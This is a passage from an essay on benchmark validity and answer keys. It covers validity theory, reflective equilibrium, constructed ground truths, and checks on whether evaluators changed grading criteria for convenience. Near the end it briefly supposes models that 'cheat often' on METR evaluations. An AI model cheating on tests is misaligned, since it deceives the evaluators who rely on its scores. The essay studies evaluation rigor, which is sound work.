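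This freedom to revise could protect any test from criticism. If an anxiety test failed to detect anxiety in patients awaiting surgery, a researcher could claim that surgery is relaxing instead of faulting the test. Cronbach and Meehl therefore wanted a changed interpretation to be tested on new data before anyone relied on it.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply validity theory to benchmarks. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, which researchers should state and test. Even the modest conclusion that a model will do about as well on new items of the same kind needs such assumptions. That conclusion is justified if the items are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population and numerous enough, though weaker conditions may suffice.

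Broader conclusions require more evidence. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers have treated better scores on it as progress in image classification generally. To justify that, they need evidence that the improvement carries over to other collections and that ImageNet's task is a fair example of image classification. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did poorly. Before concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable, they would have to rule out other explanations for the poor results, such as too few participants or missing information about them.

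Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure that researchers repeat as needed:

1. State the conclusion they want to draw.
2. List the conditions under which the score would support it.
3. Collect evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Evaluators can narrow their conclusion instead of changing the criterion. If many items in a toxicity benchmark turn out to have two defensible labels, for example, they can keep the existing answer key and report how often a system matches the label most raters chose, rather than claim to measure how well it recognises toxicity.

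### Reflective equilibrium

People often have no theory that makes precise predictions about qualities such as harmfulness. They have general principles and opinions about particular cases, and can use each to correct the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this process for rules of reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the state in which principles and judgements fit together reflective equilibrium.

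Suppose a developer's principle is that a good reply never criticises the user. She then reads a reply that tells someone not to drive home after four drinks. She is sure it is good, so she changes the principle to allow criticism that protects people from harm. She then reconsiders a reply that praised a user's plan to spend his pension on lottery tickets, and under the new principle she changes its grade from good to bad.

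The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that this procedure may only rearrange people's prejudices. He argued that if the judgements had no credibility to begin with, making them consistent would not give them any. Similarly, in probability theory, agreement between independent witnesses adds nothing if each report is worthless on its own. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave a related example in 1980. Many people think that black is more likely after a long run of red at roulette. Their bets may be perfectly consistent with this rule, but both the rule and the bets are wrong.

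Rawls's method has some protection against this. He started from *considered* judgements, which exclude those people make when they are upset or stand to gain from the answer. Norman Daniels gave a fuller reply in 1979, defending what Rawls had called wide reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements must also fit background theories with independent support. The roulette players would have to consider probability theory and the casino's records, which would count heavily against their rule.

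A grader of medical advice might dislike replies in simple English and explain her low marks by a principle of "professional tone". Her grades and her principle would agree, but only because she adjusted one to the other. If a test showed that patients understood the simple replies better and made fewer mistakes with their medicine, she would have a reason to change both. The reply to Brandt is convincing where this kind of evidence exists. It is weaker on questions such as how blunt a doctor should be with a dying patient, because people's background theories may contain the same prejudices as their judgements.

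### Whether every ground truth is constructed

Högberg and colleagues think every answer key involves choices, as these cases do. They define ground truths as the product of decisions about what the problem is, whose knowledge counts, how to interpret observations and which values to record. Even direct measurement requires someone to choose an instrument, a place and a time. They conclude that each ground truth is one of many that people could have made, and that its reliability is "situated", meaning that it holds only in a particular context.

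Their examples show that these choices matter. In the 1990s computers had little memory, so the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28. Thousands of programs trained on the collection can read only images of that size. Creators of public collections of MRI scans processed the images in ways they didn't document, which made the task easier. A model trained on those scans performed 47% worse when researchers tried it on newly collected ones.

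People choose the labels in a key, but their choice alone doesn't make the labels true. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of new craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if there was an earlier picture without it. They say it is likely that some genuinely fresh craters were labelled "not fresh". This makes sense only if "fresh" means "recently formed", because when a crater formed doesn't depend on the catalogue. If "fresh" simply meant "has pictures from before and after", those labels would be correct.

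Högberg and colleagues also reject the idea of the expert as an oracle, because medical experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. This is good evidence that experts are fallible, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether there is a fact for them to be wrong about. If two radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is malignant, the usual explanation is that one of them is wrong. If two raters disagree about whether a comment is toxic, the explanation may instead be that the instructions allow both answers.

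Jaton goes further in his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, where he calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary" because people construct them deliberately. "Limited" seems right, but a deliberate choice can have good reasons behind it. A map-maker chooses the scale and whether to show footpaths because a hiker and a lorry driver need different maps. A map that puts a village on the wrong side of the river is still wrong, even though every map is a human construction.

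The practical advice of Högberg and colleagues applies whether or not this question is settled. They ask benchmark makers to record their choices and, where they can, to build several answer keys for the same problem and compare the results. The comparison shows which conclusions depend on a particular choice, but it won't reveal a mistake that all the keys share.

### Telling a reasoned change from a convenient one

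If a developer changes a criterion after seeing some scores, people can ask whether she would have made the same change if it had moved the scores the other way. A developer who accepts "Nike" without the hashtag because her readers search for brand names could say yes. The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" might find that harder, because they would presumably have kept the stricter rule if the model had listed only proper nouns. They need some other reason to think that "most" is good enough.

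People are not reliable witnesses to what they would have done, so it helps to look for signs that others can check:

- The developer can give a reason for the change that doesn't mention how any system scored.
- Someone who doesn't know which system produced which output finds the reason convincing.
- The developer applies the new criterion to every system and to outputs she has already graded, and reports the old scores beside the new ones.
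- The criterion also works on outputs that nobody used in writing it.

*Agreement Without Alignment* made a change that does well on this test. Its procedure at first selected no more than five parts of a grading scheme for editing. A rehearsal showed that most schemes had so few parts that the limit excluded nothing, so the paper replaced it before the evaluation began, when there were no results that could have influenced the change. The Mars classes are harder to judge. According to Högberg and colleagues, the investigators made the five-class key after seeing the 74%, which is a reason to ask whether mission planners needed only five classes. There would be less reason for suspicion if the original scheme had included the broader classes.

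A rule set before grading can still be a poor one. METR might decide, for example, that counting all cheating as failure is a bad way to measure models that cheat often. It could reasonably change the rule if it explained why and rescored earlier models, but the new rule would be suspect if METR adopted it only for a model whose score seemed too low.

Fresh outputs guard against a bias that can affect even honest developers. Suppose a system's true score is 70% under each of ten equally reasonable criteria, and a developer tries each criterion on a separate sample of 100 outputs. Chance will typically move each score by four or five points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will average about 77%. If she used the same sample for all ten, the scores would tend to rise and fall together, so the effect would be smaller. She may choose the criterion with the highest score and sincerely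 believe it is the best, but she should expect a score of about 70% on new outputs.
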